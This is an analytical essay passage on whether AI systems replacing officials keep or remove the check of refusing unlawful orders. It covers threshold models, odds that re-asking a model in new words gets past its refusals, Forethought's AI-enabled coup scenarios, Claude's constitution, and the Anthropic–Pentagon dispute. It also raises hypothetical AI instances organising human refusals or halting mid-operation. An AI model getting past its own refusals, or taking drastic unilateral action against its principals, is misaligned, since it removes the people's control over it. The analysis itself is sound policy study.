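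The requirement is this strict because the original office had no more refusers than it needed. If an eighth lawyer with a threshold of 0 joined, each copy would need to count for only two thirds of a colleague. The Korean juniors who had an AI on their side felt less marginalised but no safer, which doesn't suggest that real people would count a copy for even that much.

The copies could persuade lawyers to refuse even if no lawyer counts them as colleagues. Suppose the copies explain their refusal so well that every lawyer's private preference for opposing the order rises by 0.3. Under the earlier payoffs, each threshold falls by three, so the six lawyers who were holding back now have thresholds of 1 to 6, and they all refuse in turn. But 0.3 is a large change, enough to take a mildly doubtful lawyer, at 0.6, almost to certainty. All six lawyers would also have changed their minds because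 of one argument, so their refusals would be only as sound as the copies' reading of the statute.

It matters which officials the system replaces. If the agency had replaced the lawyers with thresholds 7, 8 and 9 instead, the other seven would all have refused whatever the copies did. The system may be most likely to replace junior staff who draft and check documents, and nobody knows whether they tend to have lower thresholds than their seniors. In Israel, though, the officials most worried about democracy were also the most inclined to leave, and a superior who fills their posts with software doesn't have to find out what new recruits think.

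Even seven refusals might not be enough, because if the copies comply and the general counsel needs only one draft, he will have it on Monday morning.

### Signatures and hands when every copy acts alike

The best argument for uniform AI refusals applies when a general counsel needs only one signature or one draft. Twenty independent lawyers can stop the order only if all of them refuse, so the outcome depends on the least scrupulous one. Twenty identical copies are all equally scrupulous, so they count as one official in the formulas for stopping an order and are a stronger obstacle than the lawyers.

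The advantage of a refusal repeated by every copy depends on the system giving the same answer when asked again. If the system refuses nine times in ten and each rewording is an independent attempt, the general counsel has only a 12 per cent chance of being refused all 20 times he asks. One system that he can ask 20 times is then as weak an obstacle as 20 equally reluctant lawyers whom he can ask once each, and using the system spares him from facing anyone in person. In practice, attempts won't be fully independent, and a system that refuses a flagrant order however he phrases it keeps its advantage. But he can still go to another company's model or to a willing human, in which case the copies' refusal has delayed him by only a few hours.

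When an order needs everyone's work, staff who all refuse together are less likely to stop it than staff who decide separately. If 20 people each independently refuse one time in ten, the order has an 88 per cent chance of failing. If the agency replaces ten of them with copies that refuse just as often but always together, that chance drops to 69 per cent, because the ten copies add only as much as an eleventh person would.

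The chance that one system refuses therefore matters more than the number of copies. If a company trained its model to refuse clearly unlawful orders 99 per cent of the time, however the orders were worded, the agency would have a better safeguard than 20 people who each refuse one time in ten. If it instead trained the model to obey, every office would lose that safeguard at once.

### Staff who never refuse

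Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. AI that could do all their jobs would end this dependence, and a leader could demand systems loyal to him alone. People's reluctance to follow illegal orders, which Forethought calls "a crucial check on power", would then no longer constrain him. Strikes and civil disobedience might also fail, since the government could replace the strikers with AI.

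In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign, the press protests, the courts let him proceed, and he gives the officials' work to the systems. The resignations probably help him, because he wants the vacancies.

Forethought expects strong pressure for AI systems to follow the law, and doesn't claim that they will be slavishly loyal by default. It still worries because leaders have reasons to push for loyalty instead, crises encourage hasty decisions, and it is hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Its argument is about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to replace soldiers as well as clerks.

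The main weakness of the argument is that it may overstate how often human staff refuse. Most of Milgram's subjects obeyed to the end when they were alone with the experimenter, and hundreds of South Korean soldiers went to the National Assembly. Whether automation removes a check on a government depends on how often its staff would have refused and how often the new systems will. Forethought accepts this in its recommendations, which include rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup.

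It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. This would make refusal more effective if an operation needed all of their systems. With three systems that each independently refuse one time in ten, the operation would fail 27 per cent of the time instead of 10. But if any one system could do the job, more suppliers would make refusal less effective. Three systems that each independently refuse nine times in ten would all refuse only 73 per cent of the time. Having several suppliers protects a country against one company's hidden control over its army, but it also lets a minister try another company's system when one refuses.

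### The soldier in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to build the human check into its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training, makes the same argument about the people a tyrant needs. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Helping with the most flagrant seizures of power is on a short list of things Claude should never do, whatever the argument for them. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether the power is legitimate, for example by asking whether courts and elections still constrain it.

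A soldier who refuses to fire withholds his own shot and shows the soldier next to him that refusing is possible. An AI model can refuse more reliably than most people if its training works, but it does little to show others that they could refuse too, because usually no one is working alongside it to see the refusal.

The company doesn't ask Claude to make up for this by rallying the staff. Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own, and ideally to do so before starting a task, as a surgeon should turn down an operation instead of stopping halfway. This is because Claude often lacks context, can't consult trusted colleagues, may be the target of a deception, and can repeat an error across many conversations. Anthropic also warns Claude against nudging people towards its own views, since it talks to so many of them. An instance that tried to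 organise a refusal among the nine lawyers would go against this guidance. The company asks it only to say no and to be honest, so the lawyers would have to organise any wider refusal themselves.

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending it the same message, because its answers are more like policies than individual choices. The advice suits a system whose copies repeat each other's errors rather than cancel them out. A soldier, by contrast, decides about one crowd on one day and can be wrong without every other soldier being wrong too.

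In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) makes two objections to the passage. The first is that its comparison of Claude with a soldier may not apply to the models an army uses. Anthropic states that the document covers its general models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it, and it told *Time* magazine that models for the American military wouldn't necessarily have the same constitution.

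The other objection is that Anthropic's own staff decided what Claude should value, and publishing those values doesn't make the staff answerable to the people affected. In 2023 the company asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for an AI model, and their principles overlapped with the company's own by only about half. Abiri wants public institutions to make such decisions.

The objection about authority is stronger against a model than against a person. When Sassoon refused to drop the Adams case, she could cite her oath and the duties of her office, and she spoke only for herself. A model that refuses an order in every agency relies on a private company's document. But someone has to decide what an AI system will refuse, and a model that obeys every instruction also follows a decision that nobody voted on. The objection is strongest where competent people disagree about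 the law, and weakest when the order is to fire on protesters or cancel an election.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused the government in early 2026, and nobody could have mistaken that refusal for a glitch. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) had told the company to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

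The two sides met on 24 February. According to an account the government didn't dispute, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

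President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and calling the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". He gave departments that depended on the products six months to stop. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company sued, and estimated that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

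Every official in Washington could know about this refusal, know that everyone else knew, and see the consequences. But the available record shows no government staff following Anthropic's example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes agencies complying within days. The government's purchasing agency and its personnel office cut off access the same day. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Other agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, followed the next week.

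This compliance, like all compliance, is weak evidence that officials agreed with the president. It is also a poor test of whether they would have followed a refusal with their own, because they had nothing comparable to refuse. Anthropic had turned down the terms of a contract. No analyst had an order to carry out mass surveillance, and the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in doing so or in weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The order officials did receive was to stop using a piece of software, and few people would risk a career over that. Anyone who already thought the company was trying to dictate to the armed forces would have taken its refusal as proof.

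People outside the government found it easier to take Anthropic's side. The Clearinghouse's case record lists supporting briefs that March from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former national security officials, and from 149 former judges. It lists none from a group of serving officials, who could hardly have filed one against their own government. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if people's jobs affected their willingness to express their views more than the views themselves.

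Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, also filed a brief supporting it on 13 March, in their personal capacities. They are closer to being Anthropic's colleagues than any official is, since their employers could face the same demand, and they publicly took a position that might hurt those employers' business. But filing a brief is a way to object, not a refusal to work. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI had announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, just as Nixon had needed only one official willing to dismiss Cox. Objections from a rival's staff could stop the Pentagon only if they kept the rival from supplying it.

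The military also did not have to stop using Claude at once. Abiri cites press reports that American forces kept using it to identify targets in the war with Iran after the president's ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly. Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Abiri concludes that the constitution played no part in the dispute, and the court's account supports him on this point.

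The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the related appeal. It argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This applies the argument from elections to a company instead of a civil servant, and it is stronger here because the company has no oath or statutory duty. The argument is a weaker explanation of why declining the business led to a ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic, which had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

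The courts have split. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had meant to make "a public example" of it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority found that the department was responding to the failed negotiations, not to anything Anthropic had said in public. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

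Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused CDC researchers' questions. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable even though nobody had shown bad intent. The dissenting judge would have required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by another law firm, points out that Anthropic had long since resolved the CDC refusals. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company can't access or alter a model once the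 department has it.

The department's fear has some basis, because a model that stops halfway through an evacuation could get people killed. Anthropic's advice that Claude should decline before it starts only partly solves this, since an order's purpose may become clear late. Still, the ruling gives every company that sells AI to the government a reason to make its models refuse less. If a company does so, that one decision will make every copy it supplies less likely to refuse, and the officials who use those copies will have no way of noticing.
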